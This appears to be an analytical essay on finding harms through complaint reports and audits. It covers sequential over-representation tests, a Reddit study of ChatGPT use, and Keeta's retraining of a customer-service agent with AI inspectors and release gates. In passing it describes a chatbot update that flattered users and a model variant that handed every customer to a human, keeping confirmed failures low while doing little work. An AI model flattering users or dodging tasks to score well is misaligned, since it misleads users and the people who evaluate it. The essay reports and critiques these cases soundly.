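The operator chooses $\beta$, the degree of over-representation that would be worrying. If a group makes up 10% of vaccinated people and $\beta$ is 2, the operator tests whether the group accounts for more than 20% of the reports. Groups can overlap, so the operator can test men, people under 30 and men under 30 at the same time.

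Reports arrive one by one, and the operator wants to be alerted to harm as early as possible. An ordinary significance test is valid for a single look at the data, so an operator who repeats it after every report and stops at the first significant result will raise far too many false alarms. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level $\alpha$, however long the operator keeps testing.

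The simplest version counts the reports from each group. After $t$ reports, it raises an alarm if the count reaches

$$\theta_t = t\,\beta\mu_G^0 + C\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{G}|\,(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}\right)}$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups. The first term is the count to expect at the limit of $H_0$, and the second is an allowance for chance and repeated looks. With $C = 1/2$ the guarantee is exact. A smaller value, $\sqrt{\beta\mu_G^0(1-\beta\mu_G^0)}$, gives faster alarms, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

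The second version works like a series of bets against $H_0$. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. The logarithm of the gambler's fortune is the test statistic:

$$\omega_t = \omega_{t-1} + \ln\!\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(\mathbf{1}[X_t \in G] - \beta\mu_G^0)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[X_t \in G]$ is 1 if report $t$ comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda_t$ after each report.

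For the group with 10% of the population, when $\beta$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 1, a report from the group multiplies the fortune by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If $H_0$ is true, the chance that the fortune ever grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so a large fortune is evidence against $H_0$.

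When many groups are tested, one may look over-represented by chance. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of groups. For 29 groups and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the fortune has to reach 290 instead of 10. If the group in the example files half of all reports, that takes about 31 reports. With 1,000 groups it would take about 51, so an operator can test many subgroups without needing many more reports.

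Small groups are at a bigger disadvantage. A group that makes up 1% of the population and files 5% of the reports is over-represented by the same factor of five, but the test would need about 380 reports to flag it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests tend to flag the larger one first.

### When more reports mean more harm

An alarm shows that a group files more than its share of reports, which could also happen because its members complain more readily. To separate the two explanations, let $\rho$ be the number of reports per case of harm in the whole population and $\rho_G$ the same ratio within the group. This ratio resembles the reporting rate in the complaint formula, but it also includes reports from people who suffered no harm. Then

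$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = \mathrm{RR}_G \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

where $\mathrm{RR}_G$ is the relative risk, the group's rate of harm divided by the population's. If the operator can assume that $\rho_G$ is at most $b$ times $\rho$, an over-representation of at least $\beta$ implies a relative risk of at least $\beta/b$. For example, if no group files more than 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, a group that is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average.

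A second result gives the group's actual rate of harm, but it requires stronger assumptions. Let $\gamma^{\text{TR}}$ be the probability that a harmed member of the group reports, and $\gamma^{\text{FR}}$ the probability that an unharmed member does, both divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. If $\gamma^{\text{TR}}$ is the larger of the two, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid G) \ \ge\ \frac{\beta - \gamma^{\text{FR}}}{\gamma^{\text{TR}} - \gamma^{\text{FR}}}$$

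If $\beta$ is 1.5, $\gamma^{\text{TR}}$ is 2 and $\gamma^{\text{FR}}$ is 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. The operator can't determine either $\gamma$ from reports alone, and has to assume values or estimate them from other data.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after covid-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people by sex and age into 29 groups and set $\alpha$ to 0.1. The table shows how many reports each test needed.

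| Test | $\beta$ | Alarm for men aged 18 to 29 | Alarm for boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 2 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Betting | 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |
| Counting, exact | 2 | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Counting, approximate | 2 | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |

All the tests flagged young men first, which is unsurprising because regulators did not open vaccination to 12- to 15-year-olds until May. The order of the reports mattered somewhat. When Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the runs, the exact counting test in about 20, and the approximate counting test in all 100.

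This is good evidence that a few dozen reports can identify a subgroup, but the researchers knew what to look for. They tested only myocarditis, which doctors had already drawn attention to in case reports. They also lacked vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they multiplied the share for each age group by the share for each sex, which assumes the same balance of men and women at every age.

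The mortgage experiment was harder. A 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, found racial disparities in US loan approvals even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by sex, race and age. They counted an applicant as harmed if a lender refused the loan even though the applicant's debts were low relative to income.

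The loan data don't show who complained, so the researchers simulated reports under three assumptions about who would file them. In the first, applicants with healthy finances reported 90% of refusals and those with the worst finances 10%. In the second, everyone reported. The third reversed the first, so most reports came from people with a weak case. The table gives the average results of the betting test over 100 runs. "Risk" is the true relative risk of the first group flagged.

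| Who reports most | Reports needed, $\beta$ = 1.2 | Risk | Reports needed, $\beta$ = 1.8 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even with misleading reports, the first group flagged had a risk well above average, though the theory didn't guarantee this. In the third simulation, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so a $\beta$ of 1.2 guaranteed a relative risk of only 0.44. The faster, approximate counting test did worse in one case, with a $\beta$ of 1.6 and the same misleading reports. It raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

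The number of reports needed rose steeply with $\beta$, and in the first simulation the exact counting test never raised an alarm when $\beta$ was 1.8. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low $\beta$ and raising it, which is statistically valid on the same data. Real applicants would also report far less often. If only 1% of refused applicants complained, collecting 519 reports would take about 52,000 refusals.

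### Harm that leaves no excess of reports

The condition on reporting limits how much a group may over-report, which protects against false alarms but doesn't help a group that under-reports. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 10% of whom belong to a quiet group. The service harms 10% of this group and 5% of everyone else. Members of the group report 2% of the harms they experience, while other users report 4%.

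| | Quiet group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Users harmed | 100 | 450 |
| Reports | 2 | 18 |

The group makes up 10% of users and files exactly 10% of reports, so the reports don't show that it is harmed at twice the rate of other users. Its relative risk compared with the whole population is 1.82, but it files only 0.55 times as many reports per harm, and the two factors cancel. More data doesn't help, because with a million users the group would still file 10% of reports (200 of 2,000). It would have to report about 2.5% of its harms before even a $\beta$ of 1.2 could reveal its higher rate of harm.

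A vocal minority can produce the opposite error. If another group of the same size suffered harm at the ordinary 5% rate but reported 8% of those harms, it would file 4 of 22 reports and appear over-represented by a factor of 1.82.

Mass complaints from other people can also hide a group whose own behaviour hasn't changed. If a group had filed 20% of the CFPB's complaints in 2024, and people outside it had filed all the additional complaints in 2025, its share would have fallen below 10%.

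### What outside information would reveal it

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of users, whether or not they complained. If the operator examined 400 users from the quiet group and 400 others, it would expect to find about 40 cases of harm in the quiet group and 20 among the others. The difference of five percentage points would exceed the margin of error of about 3.6 points. The operator could then calculate each group's reporting rate by dividing the number of reports by the estimated number of harms.

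*Aggregated Individual Reporting* mentions verifying some reports as a way to learn about reporting behaviour. This reveals how many reports are false, but not how many harmed users never reported. In the example, all 20 reports are true, and the other 530 harmed users are missing from the database.

Sometimes the operator already has a complete record. Lenders know whom they refused, and the mortgage data that Dai and colleagues used to simulate complaints also give each group's refusal rate. With such data, nobody needs complaints to find the disparity, though complaints might still explain how it arose. In Raval's fraud cases, the companies' customer databases similarly listed the victims.

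A private loan refusal won't produce duplicate reports the way a problem with a New York street tree does. Reports from third parties are more promising. A doctor who has to report a patient's heart problem to VAERS does so even if the patient would never have filed a report. The patient must still see a doctor first.

The operator can also compare a group's share of reports with its past share. Suppose the quiet group originally suffered harm at the same 5% rate as everyone else, and then an update doubled the group's rate. Its share of reports would have risen from 5.3% to 10%. An operator tracking the share over time would notice the rise, even if the 10% looked normal for the group's size. This method works only if the group's willingness to report stays the same, and it can't reveal a harm that was there from the start.

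### Reporting systems for AI

*Aggregated Individual Reporting* proposes similar databases for AI systems. People affected by a particular system would report their experiences, the administrator would analyse the reports together over time, and certain results would lead to action. According to the paper, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they can't show how often one system fails a particular group.

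The administrator could be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity. For example, one hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. A hospital can warn its staff about a recurring error and press the manufacturer to fix it. The manufacturer could fix the error itself, but it could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. Outsiders depend on publicity or legal pressure, and their funding often runs out.

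Social media already serves as an informal reporting system, but faults that are easy to post about get more attention. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update affected nearly everyone and was easy to mock in a screenshot, so complaints spread quickly on X. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners with severe delusions that seemed to involve ChatGPT, but these accounts did not get as quick a response. The paper suggests that likes and reposts on X made it obvious how many people agreed, whereas Reddit threads read as individual stories.

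Collecting reports systematically can reveal harms that such posts miss. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to gather reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The results showed that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

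The paper concedes that such feedback is one-sided, which is the reason the CFPB gave for no longer publishing consumers' accounts. One-sidedness is a serious problem when judging a single complaint, because the company may have a good answer. It matters less when comparing groups, provided that they file unfounded complaints at similar rates. Organised campaigns make those rates differ, and people who don't know about the system won't appear in it.

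### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an informal source can reveal. It analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, between December 2022 and November 2025. These people posted 1.5 times each on average, whereas the protest over GPT-4o was the work of a few prolific accounts.

The researchers derived topics from the posts rather than choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each text with a few features from a larger set, and used a language model to name the features and label the posts. They removed generic and irrelevant features, which left 86. They then measured how often each appeared over time and whether its trend changed at one of 12 major OpenAI releases.

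Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about attachment to it both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Both were still rare, with 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment over the three years. Only 364 posts were about both, so these seem to be largely separate groups of users. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not attachment told a personal story of the chatbot's benefits, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A count of complaints would have missed these satisfied users, including any whom the chatbot was harming.

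To see whether anyone could have noticed the rise at the time, the researchers built a monitoring system called PuLSE. It uses a sequential test like those above, but compares a topic's frequency with its own past frequency instead of a population share. With an allowed increase of 5%, the test would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the April update.

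That date depends on hindsight, because the researchers chose to monitor therapy knowing it had become important. A feature about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time. The system also had to recognise the topic properly, and the test never raised an alert when it used features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts. An alert would have shown only that people were writing more about therapy, and someone would still have had to find out whether the chatbot was harming them.

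The study also shows why silence on a forum is hard to interpret. Posts about programming became less common, although programmers were still using ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues suggest that people post about what seems new or moves them, and stop posting about everyday uses. People could also stop posting about a routine failure that nobody had fixed.

Strong feelings make users more likely to report harm. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the change, and at least 406 of these, or 30.5%, involved emotional use of the chatbot. According to a usage study that Dai and colleagues cite, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. They see the gap as some evidence of how much the change affected these users. That is plausible, but the 16-fold difference depends on both how many people the change hurt and how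 readily they posted about it. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of complaints and the other is a share of messages.

### Whose reports stand for the public

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so even an accurate analysis of r/ChatGPT leaves out many people. Dai's essay *Who is the public?* (2026), about a workshop she held in Berkeley that August, discusses who should represent the public when researchers evaluate AI.

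Much of AI's effect on society comes through the people who use it. Their conversations show what they do in real situations, but rarely why they do it or what happens afterwards. Usage data also leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it, who may include people objecting to a new data centre nearby.

Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them questions, which gives more control over who takes part. But participants in a typical academic study earn at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the workshop produced no good account of how this affects who signs up. Dai trusts opinion polls only for rough judgements, but even a rough poll can correct a false impression. One presented at the workshop found that AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

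A third approach is to let anyone submit a report. This includes people whom no researcher thought to recruit, but of the three approaches it depends most on who chooses to report. It also makes the over-representation test harder to apply, because the test requires knowing each group's share of the people who could have reported.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the test's result. Suppose a hospital lets patients report errors in AI-written notes through its website. Patients with limited English make up 5% of the website's users but 15% of all patients, and they file 10% of the reports. That is twice their share of the website's users, which gives the hospital reason to investigate. But it is less than their share of all patients, so if the hospital used that comparison, the test would not flag a problem.

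## A customer-service agent repaired from its own failures

A company can inspect its system's work for failures that nobody complained about. Keeta, the international food-delivery brand of the Chinese company Meituan, does this for its AI customer-service agent, which handles late meals, missing items, refunds and cancellations. The agent works in several languages in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar.

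Keeta has used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for customer service and wants to replace it with its own smaller model, CARE-31B, which is cheaper to run. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrains this model on its own mistakes. The researchers decided against training it on satisfaction ratings because most customers never leave one, and those who do may be rating the courier or the food.

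### From a failed conversation to a new version

CARE-31B started as Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model. Keeta first trained it on past conversations from the GPT-5.4 system, then let it answer part of the live traffic. One conversation from this period shows how the repair loop works. On 1 August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that Keeta had taken their money without confirming the order, and named the restaurant. The agent looked up an order from a different restaurant, delivered three days earlier. The customer corrected it, and the agent acknowledged the correction but showed the old order again. The customer clicked "confirm", and the agent transferred them to a human before anyone had checked the right order.

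An outside AI model, not CARE-31B, inspects live conversations around the clock. It gives each one a suspicion score and analyses a selection in detail. A separate reviewer then challenges the analysis and decides whether the conversation contains a failure, shows expected behaviour or is inconclusive. The inspectors don't see which version of the agent answered or any earlier quality label, because either could bias their judgement. They confirmed the Saudi case as a failure in 18.5 minutes.

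Keeta looks for the cause of a failure only once it is confirmed. The fault may lie in the model, the written procedure it follows, a software tool or the inspection itself. In the Saudi case, a tool had kept returning the old order, so the model may not have been the only cause. Where possible, Keeta replays a conversation with one component changed at a time. Engineers fix faulty tools and procedures, and only the model's own errors become training data, because the model might otherwise learn to work around a broken tool.

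Another AI model writes each repair by finding the agent's first wrong decision and making the smallest correction that the information available at that moment supports. For example, if a tool had reported only that a courier had not picked up the food, the repair can remove the agent's claim that the restaurant was still cooking, but it can't add an order status that became known later. An independent verifier has to accept each repair.

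The retraining method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of the model. The student sees the original conversation up to the mistake and writes a new answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, also sees the diagnosis and the repair. At each position in the student's answer, training compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word):

$$\ell_t = \max\Big(\sum_{v \in S_t} q_t(v)\,\big[\log q_t(v) - \log p_t(v)\big],\ 0\Big)$$

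Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and $S_t$ contains the 32 tokens with the highest teacher probabilities. Lowering this loss moves the student towards the response it would have given with information about the mistake. The method works with very little data, and the latest version needed 280 repairs. With the same repairs, training the model to copy the corrected text made it unusable. Using direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the corrected text to the original made it hand customers to a human straight away.

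Each new version then goes through 559 simulated cases, in which an AI model plays the customer and software tracks orders and refunds. To pass a case, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing forbidden and reach the right result. Telling the customer about a refund doesn't count unless the agent issued it. The inspection procedure also looks for failures in these simulated conversations. If the combined result is at least as good as the deployed version's, Keeta compares the new version with GPT-5.4 on live traffic, and a person decides whether to release it.

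### Equal shares in the initial training data

In an early snapshot of Keeta's traffic, one type of problem made up 37.8% of all conversations. Sampling in proportion to traffic would have given that problem 37.8% of the training data too. Keeta instead gives every category an equal share, unless a category has too few conversations to fill it. Such a category contributes everything it has, and the others divide the rest:

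$$n_j = \min(c_j, \lambda), \qquad \sum_j n_j = M$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of usable conversations in category *j*, $n_j$ is the number selected from that category, and $M$ is the total number to select. The limit $\lambda$ is set so that the $n_j$ add up to $M$.

Suppose the budget is 60 conversations and three categories have 80, 30 and 10 available. An equal split would take 20 from each, but the smallest category has only 10. The other two share the remaining 50, so $\lambda$ is 25.

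| Conversations available | Selected in proportion | Selected by equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |

Keeta applies the rule three times. It first divides the budget among Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and a group of the other four Gulf states. It then divides each group's share among types of problem, and each of those shares among the group's regions. The training settings imply a total of about 15,000 conversations, so each of the four groups would supply about 3,700 if it had that many.

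This rule keeps larger groups from getting more weight, much as Sagawa and colleagues did in their experiments by showing a model equally many examples from every group. But it equalises only the amount of data, while a max-min objective is based on how well the agent serves each group.

Keeta also screens out conversations with language errors by the agent, visible mistakes or missing evidence, and applies the rule only to the rest. The screening is sensible, since the model would otherwise learn to repeat the mistakes. However, if GPT-5.4 served one group badly, more of that group's conversations would be removed. The group could then end up with fewer examples than the others, and a category with no usable conversations would get none.

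Language is not one of the categories. If 95% of the usable Saudi conversations were in Arabic, about 95% of the Saudi training examples would probably be in Arabic, however large the Saudi share was.

### Which conversations the inspectors choose

Detailed inspection is expensive, so Keeta can't apply it to every conversation. It fills the available slots from three pools:

- conversations with high suspicion scores and strong evidence of a fault
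- borderline conversations, whose scores lie near the threshold for suspicion
- conversations that look harmless or belong to rare categories

Choosing only the most suspicious conversations would find the most failures per inspection, but mainly of kinds the system already recognises. Confirmed failures become examples for the model that assigns the suspicion scores, so it would get better at detecting familiar faults and might never learn to detect others. The pool of harmless-looking and rare conversations can reveal unfamiliar faults.

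The protection this gives depends on the number of slots, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. Suppose Keeta inspects 10 harmless-looking conversations a day, and an unfamiliar fault affects 1% of such conversations. Inspectors would see the fault about once every ten days, and would still have to recognise it.

A customer's dissatisfaction, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can raise the suspicion score, but none of these establishes a failure by itself. In another Saudi case, a customer had waited over an hour for a refund, and the agent showed an order from the wrong restaurant without mentioning the refund's status. The inspectors judged this to be expected behaviour because the customer had not yet selected an order, and until then the procedure allowed the agent only to ask for one. The order shown was a suggestion that the customer could reject.

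This approach helps quiet groups because inspectors can confirm a failure even if the customer never complained. It also prevents a few angry customers from deciding what Keeta repairs. But the inspectors judge the agent against Keeta's own procedures. If a procedure works badly for some customers, perhaps because they find the list of orders confusing, an agent that follows it exactly will pass. The scoring model then learns from that verdict to treat similar conversations as harmless. Keeta does revise faulty procedures, but it looks for them only after the inspectors confirm a failure.

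### Caps on later repairs

A few kinds of failure recur constantly with almost identical repairs, so Keeta uses a different safeguard for the later training data and limits how many examples of each kind it includes. For the deployed model, it typically kept at most two examples of each repeated pattern of requests for a human and at most five of each pattern of formulaic comforting. It kept all distinct errors that combined several faults, and it didn't adjust the mix further.

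Such caps can greatly reduce a common failure's share of the examples. If one failure occurs 100 times and two others occur once each, the common failure makes up 98% of the examples without a cap, but only half with a cap of two per failure.

Jiang and colleagues write that the caps help preserve rare regions as well as rare types of problem. They may do so where regions have different problems, but they don't guarantee it, because they apply to patterns of failure regardless of region. Suppose the same failure occurs 95 times in Saudi Arabia and 5 times in Hong Kong. If Keeta picks two of these examples at random, there is a 90% chance that both come from Saudi Arabia. The repair may still work in Hong Kong, but not if the failure there has a different cause, such as the way customers phrase the request.

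A small region also has no guaranteed minimum share of the repairs. A region with 1% of the traffic and an average failure rate would supply about three of 280 repairs before any capping, but it could have had a much larger share of the initial training data.

### Results over five iterations

The table shows the model after its initial training (V0) and after each of the five repair rounds. "Confirmed failures" is the share of simulated conversations in which the inspectors confirmed a failure. Satisfaction is the share of ratings of four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4 over the same period.

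| Version | Confirmed failures | Simulation accuracy | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 6.42% | 93.0% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | 96.10 | – |

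Confirmed failures fell by 69% and ended at less than half of GPT-5.4's rate. With 559 cases, a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Almost half of the improvement came in the last round, when confirmed failures dropped from 23 to 11. Changes of a few cases between the other versions mean little.

The true failure rates are probably higher than those in the table. A conversation counts as a failure only if the system selects it for detailed inspection and the reviewer confirms the fault. Inconclusive and uninspected conversations stay in the total, which lowers the rate, so Jiang and colleagues call it a conservative observed rate.

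The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. V0 was 4.6 points below GPT-5.4, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). V5 was 1.7 points above it, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. Jiang and colleagues describe this as parity, which is plausible, but a modest loss is also possible. The comparison also assumes that customers are equally likely to leave a rating for either model.

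The combined score did not reliably track satisfaction either. It rose between V0 and V1 while the gap to GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points, although small numbers of ratings may explain part of the widening.

V5's satisfaction results also varied by type of problem.

| Type of problem | V5 compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Food quality | +5.9 points |
| Late delivery | +4.3 |
| Handing over the meal (the largest category) | +1.0 |
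| Order acceptance | −1.8 |
| Refunds and compensation | −3.3 |

Jiang and colleagues treat these figures as indicative only, because each category had few ratings. If the pattern is real, the model improved on average but gave worse service to customers seeking refunds.

### A strict criterion and a looser gate

The paper defines when a new model is good enough to replace the old one. For every operating context $c$, it must satisfy

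$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \ge Q_{\text{old}}(c) - \delta, \qquad H_{\text{new}}(c) \le H_{\text{old}}(c), \qquad K_{\text{new}} < K_{\text{old}}$$

$Q$ is the quality of service, $H$ the rate of serious rule violations, $K$ the average cost and $\delta$ a small permitted loss of quality. Under this criterion, better service in one context can't make up for worse service in another.

The release gate for each new version works differently. It combines simulation accuracy $A$ and the rate of confirmed failures $R$, both in per cent, into one score:

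$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[A + (100 - R)\big]$$

A new version passes this stage if it scores at least as high as the deployed version, so a gain on one measure can offset a loss on the other. That happened in the last round, when V5 failed about six more simulated cases than V4 but had 12 fewer confirmed failures.

Counting both measures is useful. The version that handed customers over immediately had confirmed failures in only 1.88% of conversations, fewer than V5, because it made few decisions that could go wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Its combined score was therefore 56.61, and the gate would have stopped it. Separate limits on the two measures would also have stopped it, without letting a good result on one offset a bad result on the other.

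The gate is much less useful when a fault affects only a small group. Suppose 11 of the 559 simulated cases, or 2%, come from one small region, and a new version hands nearly all of those customers over immediately. If the new version passes only 15% of those cases, overall accuracy falls by about 1.6 points. If confirmed failures also fell by 2.1 points, as they did in the last round, that would more than offset the loss, and the new version would pass. The satisfaction test would probably miss a problem in such a small group too. The person who approves the release could notice it only if someone had broken down the results by group.

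Jiang and colleagues say that the strict criterion describes the aim, not the test for each update, so the looser gate doesn't contradict it. However, their results don't show that the model has met this aim. The paper compares V5 with GPT-5.4 overall, not context by context. V5's simulation accuracy is 2.7 points lower, and the paper doesn't say how much quality loss $\delta$ allows. Only the cost condition is clearly met, since full replacement would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

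Even a gate that followed the criterion exactly might not protect a minority group. An operating context consists of the written procedure, the available tools and the prompts, so two customers who write in different languages but fall under the same procedure belong to the same context. Good service for one could hide bad service for the other. Protecting minority groups would take either a gate for each user group or a limit on negative flips. Both would need enough test cases from each group to tell a real loss from chance.

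### Missing results by region and language

Jiang and colleagues give no results by region or language, so it's unclear whether failures fell in all seven regions or whether some customers got worse service as the average improved. The 11 confirmed failures of V5 might be spread evenly, or nine of them might be among 40 cases from one region. That region's failure rate would then be 22.5%, while the overall rate would still be 1.97%.

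Tests of other AI agents suggest that differences between languages can be large. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in 4,500 calls. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The average drop across these five languages would be at most 6.5 points. The agents also missed more responses in Korean and interrupted more often in Mandarin, so a repair based on failures in one language might not help in another.

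Arabic is especially important to Keeta because five of its seven regions are Gulf states. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) found that open models were 5–10% less accurate on average at calling software tools when users wrote in Arabic. Keeta's agent relies on such tools to look up orders and issue refunds. That study used mostly machine-translated questions in standard Arabic, but many customers write in dialect. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models on multiple-choice questions and found substantially lower scores in five dialects, including Saudi and Emirati, than in standard Arabic. Training on real customer conversations may well have narrowed these gaps for Keeta's model, but the published results don't show whether it did.

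Results by region would help, and Keeta already labels each training conversation with its region, but results by language would still be needed. The United Arab Emirates has 11 million people from more than 200 countries, according to the headline of *1100万人口来自200余个国家 美团Keeta如何在阿联酋做外卖？* (2026), a Caixin news report on Keeta's business there. In that region's results, good service for Arabic speakers could hide bad service for people who write in Hindi or English.

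There are probably too few satisfaction ratings for a useful breakdown by region. If about 70% of customers gave four or five stars, the uncertainty in V5's result would imply roughly 700 ratings per model. An even split across seven regions would leave 100 ratings per model in each region, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Simulated cases are easier to add, so Keeta could write more for small regions and languages.

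The inspectors may also be better at finding failures in some languages than in others. This would have the same effect as reporting bias, because service would look better in languages where they miss more failures, and fewer repairs would come from those languages.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges are this uneven. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites very low agreement between an AI judge and human raters in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. The choice of judge can matter as much as the language. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), two AI models judged in Arabic whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. For one type of requirement, Gemini accepted 38% and GPT-4o 15%. These studies concern other tasks and partly older models, so they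 don't show that Keeta's inspectors have the same problem.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking AI judges separately in each language before using them. Jiang and colleagues say they have not yet reported how well their inspection agrees with human judgements across languages. To find out, Keeta could have fluent speakers review a random sample of conversations in each language, including those the inspectors passed or never examined.

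### Keeping failures that occur once

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) acts at an earlier stage, when the system groups errors, to try to keep rare failures from being overlooked. The method, developed at Huawei, leaves the AI model unchanged and improves its harness (the prompts, tools and other software around it). The agent works through training tasks with known answers in batches of 40. When it fails a task, the system looks for a successful attempt from an earlier run in which the agent was given the answer, and finds the first step where the two attempts differ. It then groups the failures by cause and edits the harness to fix them.

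Many grouping methods force every case into one of a fixed number of clusters, so a rare failure can disappear into a larger cluster with a different cause. HarnessEvolve allows a cluster with a single member. This keeps the rare failure visible but doesn't ensure a repair, because the system is also told to prioritize severe causes and those with more cases. A rare, mild failure could rank last in every batch.

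On questions about cloud networks, HarnessEvolve raised the accuracy of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B from 43.4% to 86.9%, while the best competing method reached 65.3%. Without grouping errors, accuracy was 68.6%. That comparison supports grouping failures with a common cause, but provides little evidence about protecting rare ones, since without groups every failure is already treated separately. A better test would compare HarnessEvolve with a version that merges single cases into larger clusters, and measure accuracy on tasks with rare causes of failure.

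HarnessEvolve's release gate could also let rare failures through. It accepts an edit if accuracy doesn't fall on the current batch and falls by no more than 2.5 points on either of the two previous batches. In a batch of 40, 2.5 points is one task. If a rare kind of task appears once per batch, an edit could break it in both earlier batches and still pass, as long as it fixed enough other tasks in the current one. The next edit could then break another rare kind of task, because the gate compares each new version only with the latest accepted one. At the end of each pass through the training data, the system tests all accepted versions on separate tasks and keeps the best, but it compares them by average accuracy.

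Other developers deliberately give priority to failures that recur. Ecdysis, described in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), uses recurrence across tasks to decide which failures the harness should handle. This makes sense if a single failure is likely to be an accident, and it avoids filling the prompts with special cases. But an operator who sees only one failure from a small group can't tell whether it was an accident or the group's usual experience. Rerunning the task, along with similar ones, would help distinguish the two, and would be a much smaller burden than waiting for more members of the group to run into the fault.

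## Testing repairs on users who did not complain

Keeta's inspectors can find a failure only after a customer has run into it. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025) followed three AI product teams that tried to find faults earlier by going through their own screens as an unfamiliar kind of user would. One product explained the moves of an AI that plays a larger version of noughts and crosses, another warned wine growers about frost, and the third planned irrigation for vineyards.

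### The GenderMag inspection

The teams used GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier), an inspection method based on five ways people differ when they use technology: their attitude to risk, their confidence with computers, whether they enjoy technology for its own sake, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn step by step or by tinkering. A fictional user called Abi avoids risk, lacks confidence with computers, uses technology only to get tasks done, reads everything first and likes a set procedure. Another fictional user, Tim, is at the opposite end of all five ranges. A team can choose Abi's age and job but not these traits.

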